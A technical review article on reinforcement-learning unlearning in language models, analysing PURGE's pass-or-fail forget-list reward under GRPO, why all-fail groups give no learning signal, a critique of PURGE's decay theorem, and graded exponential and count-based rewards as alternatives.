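# Sparse and graded rewards in reinforcement-learning unlearning of language models

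## Unlearning by reinforcement learning and the pass-or-fail reward

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces, or no longer holds, specified knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Language models learn from vast collections of internet text, and they pick up some things they should not, such as a private person's details, long passages of a copyrighted book, or advice that would help somebody make a biological weapon. In Europe, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure of their personal data. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability in GRPO-based LLM Unlearning* that organisations may also discover licensed or unsafe material in a model after training. Retraining without the unwanted documents would be the clean remedy, but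 for a large model it costs far too much to do at every request.

In practice, a model can meet one half of the definition without the other. It may stop naming a book's author but still hold the fact in its parameters, where a cleverly worded question can retrieve it. According to Balbastre and colleagues, most practical methods change how the model answers questions about the target, and their developers then test the answers, which does not prove that anything has left the parameters.

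The classic method is gradient ascent. It takes text about the target and adjusts the model's parameters to make each next word less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. The method doesn't specify what should replace the lost words, and applying it too strongly damages the model's language in general. In *RWKU*, which introduced a benchmark for forgetting famous people, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 began to collapse when they used gradient ascent to remove 30 people at once.

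Refusal tuning, which many papers call rejection tuning, fine-tunes a model to answer every question about the target with "I do not know the answer". Jin and colleagues report results for Llama 3 on a scale where 100 means that the output contains the whole of the right answer. The score on direct questions about the target person fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but when the model had to fill a gap in a sentence about that person, the score only fell from 85.9 to 72.7. The model seems to have learned little beyond refusing questions. It also refused questions that it should have answered, and its question-answering score on facts merely adjacent to the target fell from 85.3 to 45.6.

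Gradient ascent needs passages about the target, possibly the same ones the model is meant to forget, and refusal tuning needs the new answer written out word for word. Reinforcement learning needs neither, because the model samples its own answers. A program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a final result or run the code against tests. Unlearning is similar in that a few lines of code can determine whether an answer mentions Stephen King, without a second model to judge it.

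Several groups have used reinforcement learning for unlearning. RULE trains a model to refuse when appropriate, and *ASRU* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text. PURGE is the simplest version, and the later work on graded rewards builds on it.

### How PURGE builds its forget list

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) proposed PURGE, short for Policy Unlearning through Relative Group Erasure, in January 2026. Here "policy" means the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The paper was presented as a poster at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. It uses the setting of the RWKU benchmark, which supplies a person's name and a model but no text to forget, so the first step is to write down what counts as knowledge about that person.

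PURGE begins with probe questions. Zaradoukas and colleagues reuse a set that comes with the benchmark and originally served for refusal tuning, and they put every question to the model that they want to change. The answers show what this particular model produces about, say, Stephen King. GPT-4 then receives the target's name along with the model's answers and extracts the people, titles, places and other phrases that characterise him. The prompt asks for items specific to the target, rules out generic words such as "book" or "author", and caps the output at 100 entries. A manual check follows, and the 50 most descriptive items become the forget list: the names and phrases whose appearance in an answer counts as a violation. (Papers often call it the forget set.)

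The later steps all depend on this list, and if GPT-4 misses a telling fact, the training will never penalise the model for mentioning it. To test how much the choice of extracting model matters, Zaradoukas and colleagues repeated the procedure with five other models for a single target, Stephen King. They judge the results stable, but scores on fill-in-the-blank questions varied widely. On a scale where 0 means complete forgetting and 1 means none, the trained model scored 0.268 when DeepSeek R1 had compiled the list and 0.464 when Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3 had. The benchmark has only about 16 such questions per person, so noise may account for part of the gap.

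With the list in hand, the scoring rule could hardly be simpler. Write y for a completion (one answer sampled from the policy) and F for the forget list. The binary reward is

r(y) = 1 if y contains no item of F, and 0 otherwise.

An item on the forget list may consist of several words, and a completion violates it only if it contains all of them. Zaradoukas and colleagues give the example of a list with two items, the word "Apple" and the pair "rich", "man". A completion that contains both "rich" and "man" gets a reward of 0, while one that contains only "man" from the list gets 1.

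The rule checks only the wording of the text, and one of the paper's own examples shows how little the wording may need to change. Before unlearning, the model correctly gave "Paper Roses" as the debut single of the American singer Marie Osmond. Afterwards it answered "Paper Rosie", which a search for the exact title would not catch. PURGE's developers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the training erases knowledge or only makes it harder to extract.

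### From scores to training

PURGE uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to update the model based on the scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this algorithm for training a language model on mathematics. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, requires a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead samples several completions for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

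Each completion then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

In a group of eight completions where two pass and six fail, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. Training makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. All the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a completion share one advantage, so the update does not single out the name that broke the rule. If all eight completions get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

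GRPO limits how far one round of samples can push the model. For each token it takes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that produced the sample, and it maximises

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. The default in PURGE is ε = 0.2 with groups of eight, according to Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a follow-up that all three PURGE authors co-wrote. At that setting a token in a passing completion earns nothing more once it is 1.2 times as probable as before. For a token in a failing completion, the pressure stops once its probability has dropped to 0.8 of the old value.

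The remaining part of the objective is the KL penalty, which holds the policy close to a reference model. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. GRPO subtracts β times an estimate of it, and for each token that estimate is

π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

where π_ref and π_θ are the probabilities that the reference model and the current policy assign to the token. The expression is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. PURGE's default weight is β = 0.001, against 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so this is a loose tie. It may be looser still, depending on which description one follows. In the published PURGE algorithm each outer round of training begins by copying the current policy into the reference, so that the reference drifts along with the model; Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues describe a reference that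 stays frozen at the original. The PURGE paper adds a proof that, under certain assumptions, these updates keep shrinking the probability of forbidden items.

Researchers call the pass-or-fail reward sparse because it gives no credit for partial progress. A completion that names Stephen King once gets 0, and so does a completion that lists his pen name and seven of his novels. A model could therefore cut its violations from eight to one, and its reward would not change until it removed the last one.

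Zaradoukas and colleagues defend the pass-or-fail reward for its simplicity. Anyone can verify the score, there is no judge to train, and in their experience the comparison within each group is enough to make learning stable. They also admit that the sparse reward may slow training, so the follow-up paper proposes graded rewards between 0 and 1.

### The RWKU benchmark

To build the RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning) benchmark, Jin and colleagues chose 200 famous people, ranked by Wikipedia page views, because all kinds of models hold many facts about them. GPT-4 wrote questions from the Wikipedia text, and the researchers kept those that Llama 3 could answer correctly before any unlearning. This left 13,131 probes of the target knowledge. The researchers built 11,379 probes of neighbouring facts in much the same way.

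| Probe | What it involves | Good result after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | Completing a sentence from the target's Wikipedia page | Low score |
| Question answering | Answering a reworded question about the target | Low score |
| Adversarial | Answering a question that uses one of nine tricks, such as role play, a background hint or another language | Low score |
| Neighbour | Blanks and questions on related facts outside the target | High score |
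| Membership inference | Comparing the model's loss on passages about the target with its loss on unrelated passages | Higher loss on the target's passages |
| Utility | Standard tests of general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency | High score |

The probes in the first four rows use ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's output. Membership inference uses loss, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Models tend to have low loss on text from their training data, so an outsider can use low loss as evidence that a passage was in that data. If unlearning has worked, passages about the target should no longer have this telltale low loss.

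The neighbour probes test the precision of unlearning. In the benchmark's example, a model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

A model can score low on the target by refusing, by confidently giving a wrong name, or by talking about the subject in general terms, and ROUGE-L treats all of these much alike. Balbastre and colleagues warn that RWKU scores do not show which behaviour produced them. The sample answers in the PURGE paper are mostly confident errors. For example, when asked for the title of King's first published novel, the trained model answered *The Sun Also Rises*, which is by Hemingway.

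### What PURGE achieved

The main test removed one person at a time from Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Zaradoukas and colleagues report in the abstract 11% "unlearning effectiveness", with 98% of the original utility preserved and up to 46 times fewer tokens per target than competing methods. The two percentages presumably compare the trained model with the same model before unlearning. The paper doesn't define them or include them in its table of results, so the raw scores are a better guide.

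That table also covers two competing methods that train on preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer an invented description of the target to the true one, and negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the true description, as an example of what to avoid.

| Method | Fill-in-the-blank ↓ | Question answering ↓ | Adversarial ↓ | Neighbour, blanks ↑ | Neighbour, questions ↑ |
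|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.498 | 0.538 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.467 | 0.488 | 0.584 | 0.489 | 0.539 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.499 | 0.544 |
| DPO | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.600 | 0.527 | 0.542 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.431 | 0.457 |
| PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.513 | 0.525 |

PURGE lowered the three forget scores by 0.055, 0.101 and 0.120. The fill-in-the-blank score fell by about 11% of its starting value, which may be the source of the headline figure. Neighbouring knowledge changed little. NPO removed much more knowledge but also did more damage to neighbouring knowledge. Results varied widely around all these averages. The standard deviations for PURGE's forget scores range from 0.17 to 0.26, larger than any of the improvements.

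On the utility tests, general knowledge fell from 0.680 to 0.644 and truthfulness from 0.348 to 0.327, reasoning hardly changed, and factual recall rose from 0.383 to 0.423. Fluency rose by 5.5%. Some average of these could well be 98%, but it is unclear which.

The PURGE comparison with gradient ascent deserves some suspicion, because gradient ascent barely moved the question-answering score there. Jin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the same model and cut the score from 47.4 to 14.3 (out of 100) when they updated all the parameters, and to 37.8 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The people to be forgotten and the settings may have differed, but a baseline that forgets so little is easy to beat.

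The 46-fold saving refers to the amount of text in each method's forget data, and it holds only against DPO, which uses 615,585 tokens per target. The saving is 22-fold against gradient ascent and NPO, which use 298,067 tokens each, and 1.2-fold against refusal tuning. Zaradoukas and colleagues counted the tokens in the stored data files, which leaves out the completions the model generates during GRPO training, eight per prompt by default. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much computation each method needs. Their experiments took about 350 hours on one high-end GPU, and they note that a smaller forget set needs more passes to reach the same level of forgetting.

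PURGE did worse on a second benchmark, TOFU, which uses invented authors. TOFU's measure of forget quality is 1 for a model that never saw the data. On a small Llama model, the score was roughly 10⁻²² before unlearning and about 10⁻¹⁹ after PURGE, so by this measure the model forgot almost nothing. The best method in the comparison scored roughly 10⁻⁶. PURGE left the model's utility almost unchanged.

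In the follow-up paper, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues ran the binary reward again on Phi-3 Mini with PURGE's default settings, for 20 people and 1,500 training steps. This time the fill-in-the-blank score fell by 0.285, from 0.657 to 0.372, about five times the drop in the original paper. The question-answering score fell from 0.539 to 0.365, and the adversarial-probe score from 0.629 to 0.408. The unmodified model's fill-in-the-blank score also differs between the two papers, at 0.657 in the follow-up and 0.483 in the original, which suggests that the people, the questions or the scoring had changed.

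## Why a pass-or-fail reward gives little signal early in training

The binary reward gives GRPO no signal when every completion in a group fails, because they all receive the same score. It also gives a failed completion the same score whether it contains one leak or ten.

Both defects do the most harm early in training. The training questions ask about the target, and a model that knows the answers will usually give them. Zaradoukas and colleagues plotted the mean reward for 20 PURGE targets, and most of the curves began low. Since a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the mean reward is the share of completions that pass. Each curve is therefore a running estimate of the pass probability p, the chance that a sampled completion contains no forbidden item.

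### What happens when every completion fails

If all eight completions for a question about King's first published novel contain "Carrie", which is on the forget list, every reward is 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are then also 0, so every advantage has 0 in both its numerator and its denominator. PURGE avoids dividing by zero by adding about 10⁻⁸ to the denominator, which makes each advantage exactly 0. Other implementations, such as the one in *SCOPE-RL* (2026), set the advantage to 0 whenever the rewards are all equal.

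With A = 0, the clipped objective min(ρ·0, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·0) equals 0 for any probability ratio ρ, so its gradient is also 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves this as a lemma and notes that the only remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, if the objective has one. A group whose completions all receive the same reward is called inactive, while a group with differing rewards is active and yields a learning signal. A group of eight passes is also inactive, but in that case the model already does what is rewarded.

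At the first step the KL penalty has no effect either, because the policy still equals the reference model and the penalty is at its minimum. The eight wrong answers therefore leave the model unchanged. Later, active groups from other questions will have moved the model, and the penalty then pulls it back towards the reference. If the reference is the frozen original, this pulls the model towards naming King freely, though only weakly at a weight of 0.001.

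*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studied 190 math problems that a small Qwen model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. On these problems the advantage vanished and the KL term dominated the update.

The model can make progress on a question even when that question's group is inactive, because all questions share the same parameters. For example, an update from an active group on King's pen name may also make "Carrie" a little less likely. But if few questions have active groups, this indirect progress is small.

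### How often groups are inactive

GRPO samples the G completions for a prompt independently, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G and the chance that all of them pass is p^G. The two events exclude each other, which gives

P(inactive) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass probability p | Inactive groups, G = 8 | Inactive groups, G = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 19% |
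| 0.1 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | under 1% | practically none |
| 0.9 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 72% |

With groups of eight, more than half are inactive when p is below about 0.083. *DRIFT* (2026), a method that treats problems differently according to their difficulty, relies on GRPO only when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, because at least 80% of its groups of eight are active in that range.

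Larger groups work well when p is around 0.05 or 0.1, but they do very little when p is tiny. For small p, the chance that a group is active is roughly G·p, so a group four times as large is about four times as likely to be active but also takes four times as many completions. At p = 0.001, either size takes about 1,000 completions per active group. A run of 1,500 groups of eight would contain about 12 active ones. For half of the groups to be active, each would need nearly 700 completions.

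Inactive groups are common in ordinary reasoning training too. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be inactive. They also describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards inactive groups and samples more until it has enough active ones. This keeps inactive groups out of the update, but generating the discarded completions still takes compute. At p = 0.001, DAPO would sample about 125 groups of eight to find one active group.

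Using the average pass probability can also understate the share of inactive groups. Suppose half of the training questions have p = 0 and the other half p = 0.2. The average is 0.1, for which the table gives 43% inactive groups, but the actual share is the average of 100% and 17%, or 58%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that this error is always an underestimate, because the formula is a convex function of p. They measured it with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. With groups of two, the average pass probability of 0.325 implied 56% inactive groups, but the actual figure was 90%. The model had failed every attempt at 57.5% of the problems and passed every attempt at another 22.5%.

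Unlearning questions probably vary in the same way. A model can describe King's writing habits without naming a book, but if asked for the title of his first novel, it can hardly answer correctly without giving it.

In a run with groups of four, Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups and found that 69% were inactive, mostly because every attempt in the group failed. Test accuracy averaged 28.4% over seven repeats, barely above the untrained model's 25.5%. Using groups of eight raised it to 81.7%, but this gain depended on having many problems that the model could sometimes solve.

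### Whether the reward or the algorithm is to blame

A reward of 0 for all eight completions shows that all eight were bad, but GRPO loses this information when it subtracts the group's mean. Nie and colleagues replaced the mean with a fixed reference point, giving every pass an advantage of +1 and every fail an advantage of −1. Training on an all-fail group then lowers the probability of all its completions, and they prove that on average this raises the chance that at least one completion in a later group will pass. With groups of four, accuracy rose to 73.8%, though single runs ranged from 64.6% to 90.1%. With groups of eight, the improvement over using the group mean shrank to about four percentage points.

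These tests were all in mathematics, and applying the method to unlearning calls for caution. Pushing down every sampled answer when none passes amounts to gradient ascent on the model's own text about the target, with the same risk of damaging its language in general. GRPO's clipping would limit the damage from any single round of samples, but the damage could add up in a run that began with hundreds of all-fail groups.

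The inactive group therefore arises from combining the binary reward with the group comparison, and changing either could remove it. Work on unlearning has mostly changed the reward.

### What a single pass is worth

Now suppose that one completion out of eight passes. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125. The population standard deviation, which divides by eight, is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The passing completion has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each of the seven failures has (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven, gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

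In GRPO, if k of G completions pass, each pass has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) points out that no advantage can be larger than √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. A completion gets this maximum advantage when it is the only one in its group to pass.

What matters for training is the update from the whole group. Bay and Yearick prove that, before clipping and the KL penalty, it equals

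σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G

Here s₊ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the passing completions more likely, and s₋ is the corresponding direction for the failing ones. σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by when it computes advantages.

| Passes in a group of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
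| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most groups early in training contribute nothing, but a group with one pass has about two-thirds of the σ of an evenly split group, so it produces a strong update from a single completion. Early training therefore depends on luck. The update reinforces a completion that passed because it was cut short or wandered off the subject just as strongly as a sensible answer that avoids the topic.

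The reward also doesn't distinguish between failed completions. In the same group, one that names King once in an otherwise harmless paragraph has the same advantage, −0.38, as one full of his novels, so the update pushes both down equally hard. A larger group or DAPO's resampling wouldn't help, because every failed completion would still get 0, and only a reward with more than two values can separate them.

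### The average signal, early and late

A common way to summarise all this is the mean absolute advantage, which measures how hard the update pushes on a typical completion. For a large group it takes only a few lines to derive. A share p of the completions pass, each with an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). The remaining share, 1 − p, fail, each with an advantage whose size is p/√(p(1 − p)). The average is

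[p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p] / √(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

The result is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.6 at p = 0.1, and 0.2 at p = 0.01. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Actor-Curator* (2026) both use this result to argue for training on problems the model solves about half the time.

For unlearning with groups of eight, the formula overestimates the average when p is small. At p = 0.01 the true average is about 0.05, a quarter of what the formula gives, because 92% of the groups contribute 0 and the rest contribute about 0.66 each. Bay and Yearick make a similar calculation for p = 0.05, where a group of eight produces 54% of the large-group gradient and 69 completions per group are needed to reach 95%.

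The formula is symmetric, so the signal also fades late in training. At p = 0.99, when nearly every answer passes, 92% of groups of eight are inactive. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues note the problem at both stages, and their theorem on the speed of graded rewards relies mainly on the late one.

The loss of signal late in training matters less. A run that stalls at p = 0.99 leaves a model that leaks in 1% of its answers to the training questions, compared with 99% for a run that stalls at p = 0.01. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also treats the all-fail group as the central problem, because the model has not yet produced anything worth reinforcing. Late in training, clean answers are plentiful, and a single leak among seven of them has an advantage of −2.65.

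Even a 1% leak rate may be too high if the target is a private person's address, and the binary reward will be slow to remove the remaining leaks.

### Reward variance and flat landscapes

The inactive group is a sampling problem. Researchers have also studied the more general question of what would happen if an algorithm could compute the exact gradient, as if it had sampled infinitely many completions.

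Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for a prompt must be small whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small. Write V for the expected reward on the prompt. Then

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output and γ measures how sensitive the model's raw scores for the next token are to its parameters. The bound holds whether the expected reward is high or terrible. The intuition is that if nearly everything the model is likely to write earns the same reward, then shifting a little probability from one answer to another leaves the average about where it was.

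For a binary reward with probability p of passing, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.03 at p = 0.001. Unlearning tries to reverse a model's existing behaviour, which Razin, Zhou and colleagues name as a typical situation in which gradients vanish. In their experiments, three of seven text-generation datasets had many prompts with almost no reward variation and a poor average reward, and reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. Raising the learning rate didn't solve the problem. Adam, the standard optimiser, didn't solve it either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and these prompts contribute almost nothing to that gradient compared with the others. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning was the most promising remedy.

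Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the result from a single gradient to training time in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They prove that low reward variance makes the objective landscape flat, meaning that changes to the parameters barely change the objective, however accurate the reward is. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance.

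They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several rewards. One ranked every pair of answers correctly, but they had squeezed its scores close together. It improved the model significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards with more widely spread scores. Across the rewards they compared, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one pass through the data.

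Like the squeezed reward, PURGE's reward is always correct by its own standard. Its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a response passes, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01. This drop raises the theorem's lower bound on training time by a factor of about three, but the actual slowdown could be far larger.

These results may not apply directly to GRPO. The theorems concern exact gradients of the ordinary expected reward, and the main experiments in the 2025 paper use RLOO, which compares completions without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO, which does divide by it, appears only in an appendix. According to *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), the expected GRPO gradient for large groups is roughly the ordinary gradient divided by √(p(1 − p)), which makes it about ten times as large at p = 0.01. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) similarly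 finds that, after the division, the strength of the update varies with √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks much more slowly than p(1 − p) as p approaches 0.

GRPO therefore compensates for much of the flatness, but only in active groups, because a group where every advantage is 0 has nothing to rescale. With eight completions per group and a very low p, the shortage of active groups is probably a bigger obstacle than the flat landscape.

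Razin, Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that no reward is best for every starting model. A reward that gives different scores to one model's likely answers may give the same score to all of another's. The forget-list rule could therefore work quickly on a model that often avoids naming Stephen King but stall on one that always names him.

### PURGE's claim of geometric decay

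The PURGE paper seems to promise something much better than all this. Write L_t for the leakage at step t, meaning the chance that a completion contains a forbidden item (1 − p in the notation used so far). Zaradoukas and colleagues state that under GRPO

L_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηε) · L_t, and therefore L_T ≤ (1 − ηε)^T · L_0

where η is the step size and ε the clipping threshold. Leakage would shrink by at least a fixed percentage at every step and tend to zero. The stated assumption is only that rewards are 0 or 1 and that η, ε and the KL weight β are constant. It does not require any completion to pass.

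The proof depends entirely on the claim that, for every question and every forbidden completion, the zero reward and the clipping together guarantee that an update multiplies the completion's probability by at most 1 − ηε. This bound doesn't hold for an inactive group. When all eight completions fail, the reward part of the update is zero and each completion's probability stays the same, so the multiplier is 1. At p = 0.01, this happens in 92% of groups. If p were exactly 0 on every question, no group would ever be active and leakage would stay at 100%, although according to the theorem it should fall towards zero.

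The inequality can also fail in active groups. Clipping limits how far the objective pushes a token's probability, but it does not guarantee a minimum change. GRPO also acts directly only on completions it has sampled, so some of the probability it takes from "Carrie" may go to *The Shining*, which is equally forbidden.

The guaranteed rate of decay is also unclear, because the paper uses η for the step size in the assumption, the number of updates per batch in the algorithm, and the learning rate in a table of settings. That table lists learning rates of at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the competing methods. At that rate and ε = 0.2, the theorem would guarantee a reduction in leakage of only about 0.15% over 1,500 steps. If η instead meant one update per batch, leakage would fall by a fifth at every step and almost vanish within 100 steps. The paper, however, reports that leakage levels off above zero.

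To account for this, Zaradoukas and colleagues use a second version of the result, in which each update mixes in a small share of the original model. GRPO doesn't do this, but they argue that finite groups, the KL penalty and noise in the reward have a similar effect. In this version the bound tends to the original model's leakage, so it guarantees only that the trained model will end up leaking no more than the original. They count the theorem as confirmed when the reward is higher after training than before. A rising reward curve is good evidence that PURGE learned something, but it doesn't show that leakage decays geometrically.

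*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, the success probability under GRPO with binary rewards converges to a fixed point above the reference model's success probability. The analysis replaces the policy at each round with the exact optimum for that round, and it extends to ordinary gradient training only as long as the statistical errors remain small. These errors are not small with eight completions per question and a pass probability near zero, because most groups contain no passing completion and so give an estimated pass probability of exactly 0.

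## Rewards that count or weight violations

A group of eight answers that all leak would still give a training signal if the reward separated bad answers from worse ones. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues propose two rewards that do this. One counts the violations in an answer, and the other weights each violation by how closely it relates to the person to be forgotten.

### A checkable reward need not be sparse

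In their view, PURGE conflates verifiability with sparsity. They call a reward verifiable if anyone can compute it without the original training data, using only the completion, the forget list and public resources such as a language encoder. The pass-or-fail rule is both verifiable and sparse, but a program can just as easily count forbidden names, which gives a reward with many possible values.

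They then split the design of any such reward into two choices. The first is what information to keep from the answer. The program searches the text for every item on the forget list and notes how often each occurs, and it can keep all of this or only part of it. Take an answer that names *The Shining* twice and *Carrie* once:

| Information kept | Value for this answer |
|---|---|
| Whether there is any violation | Yes |
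| Match count m | 3 |
| Which items occur, and how often | *The Shining* 2, *Carrie* 1 |
| The same, plus a weight for each item's importance | *The Shining* 2 (weight 0.5), *Carrie* 1 (weight 0.4) |

Each row follows from the one below it, while the reverse is impossible. A count of 3 could also come from three different novels.

The second choice is the function that turns this information into a number between 0 and 1. It can discard differences that the first choice preserved, so a reward with many values may still be useless for a group in which every answer leaks. Balbastre and colleagues tested, among others, the reward 0.4·r + 0.6·N·r, where r is the binary reward and N is a classifier's score for how little the answer resembles a refusal. This reward takes dozens of values, but it is 0 for any answer that leaks because r is then 0.

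Balbastre and colleagues point out that the search can miss aliases and paraphrases, and counting violations does not fix this. An answer that reveals everything about King in different words earns the full reward under all the schemes in this family.

### Graded rewards before PURGE

Researchers used graded rewards for "unlearning" well before PURGE, though they used the term more loosely. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) wanted GPT-2 models to unlearn toxicity, repetition and unwanted negativity rather than facts. Their toxicity reward ran from 0 (toxic) to 1 (not toxic) and came from the Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is.

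Their repetition reward, already in use in 2022, was both graded and checkable by rule. It took the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences in a text that were repeats, subtracted each share from 1, and multiplied the results. A text with repeat shares of 20%, 10% and 5% would score 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68.

Quark pools the sampled texts from all prompts, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. It sorts the pool by score and divides it into equal bands, five for toxicity and eight for repetition. The model learns to write text of each band after a marker for that band, and at test time it receives the marker for the best one. Even if every text in the pool were toxic, the model could still learn from the least toxic fifth. With a pass-or-fail score, all the texts in such a pool would tie and the bands would be arbitrary.

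After this training, the chance that GPT-2 would produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 3.5%. Lu and colleagues also varied the number of bands and found that more bands gave lower toxicity and slightly worse language. This is some evidence that finer grading strengthens suppression, but adding bands also makes the best band more selective, so the experiment changed two things at once. When they trained on the best band alone, toxicity fell further but the text became much less fluent and varied, so the worse samples were evidently useful too.

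DeMem followed in 2023. Zaradoukas and colleagues describe it as an extension of Quark with a negative-similarity reward, which increases as the model's output becomes less similar to the original text and so encourages the model to paraphrase while keeping the meaning. That suits a publisher who objects to verbatim copying, but it wouldn't help someone who wants a fact forgotten, because a good paraphrase still contains the fact.

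### The exponential reward

The first of the two new rewards depends only on the match count m, repeats included:

r(y) = exp(−m/τ)

The decay constant τ sets how steeply the reward falls as violations increase. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues chose τ = 0.5 after trying six values. At that setting, the reward is 1 for an answer with no violations, 0.135 for one violation, 0.018 for two and 0.002 for three.

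These small rewards can still matter when an answer has several leaks. Suppose all eight answers in a group leak, with counts of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The table below gives the reward and advantage for each. For comparison, the last column uses a straight-line reward, 1 − m/10, which converts the same leak counts to rewards differently.

| Match count | Binary advantage | Exponential reward | Exponential advantage | Straight-line advantage |
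|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.018 | +2.61 | +1.32 |
| 3 (two answers) | 0 | 0.0025 | −0.09 | +0.76 |
| 4 (two answers) | 0 | 0.0003 | −0.45 | +0.21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00005 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.000006 | −0.51 | −0.90 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0000001 | −0.51 | −2.02 |

The exponential reward relies heavily on GRPO's rescaling. The mean reward is 0.0030 and the standard deviation is 0.0059. The best answer is only 0.0153 above the mean, but dividing by the standard deviation turns this into an advantage of +2.61, almost the maximum of 2.65 for a group of eight. An algorithm that only subtracted the mean would leave the advantage at 0.0153.

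The exponential reward mostly separates the best answer from the rest and hardly distinguishes five leaks from eight. The linear reward spreads the signal over the whole group and pushes hardest on the worst answer.

Because of the rescaling, the advantages also depend only on the differences between leak counts within a group. If every answer had three more leaks, each reward would be multiplied by exp(−3/τ), and so would the mean and standard deviation, so the advantages would stay the same. An answer with 10 leaks among seven answers with 11 therefore gets the same advantage as a clean answer among seven with one leak each.

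This holds only if the software preserves the tiny differences between rewards. The 10⁻⁸ that PURGE adds to the standard deviation is negligible here, but Balbastre and colleagues added 10⁻⁴ in their experiments with other rewards. With that setting, three extra leaks per answer would cut the best answer's advantage from 2.61 to 0.33. They also rounded their classifier's scores to two decimals so that GRPO would not magnify meaningless fluctuations into advantages. That is sensible for a classifier, but the differences between exponential rewards reflect exact counts, and rounding would turn the reward for three or more leaks into 0 and make the group inactive again.

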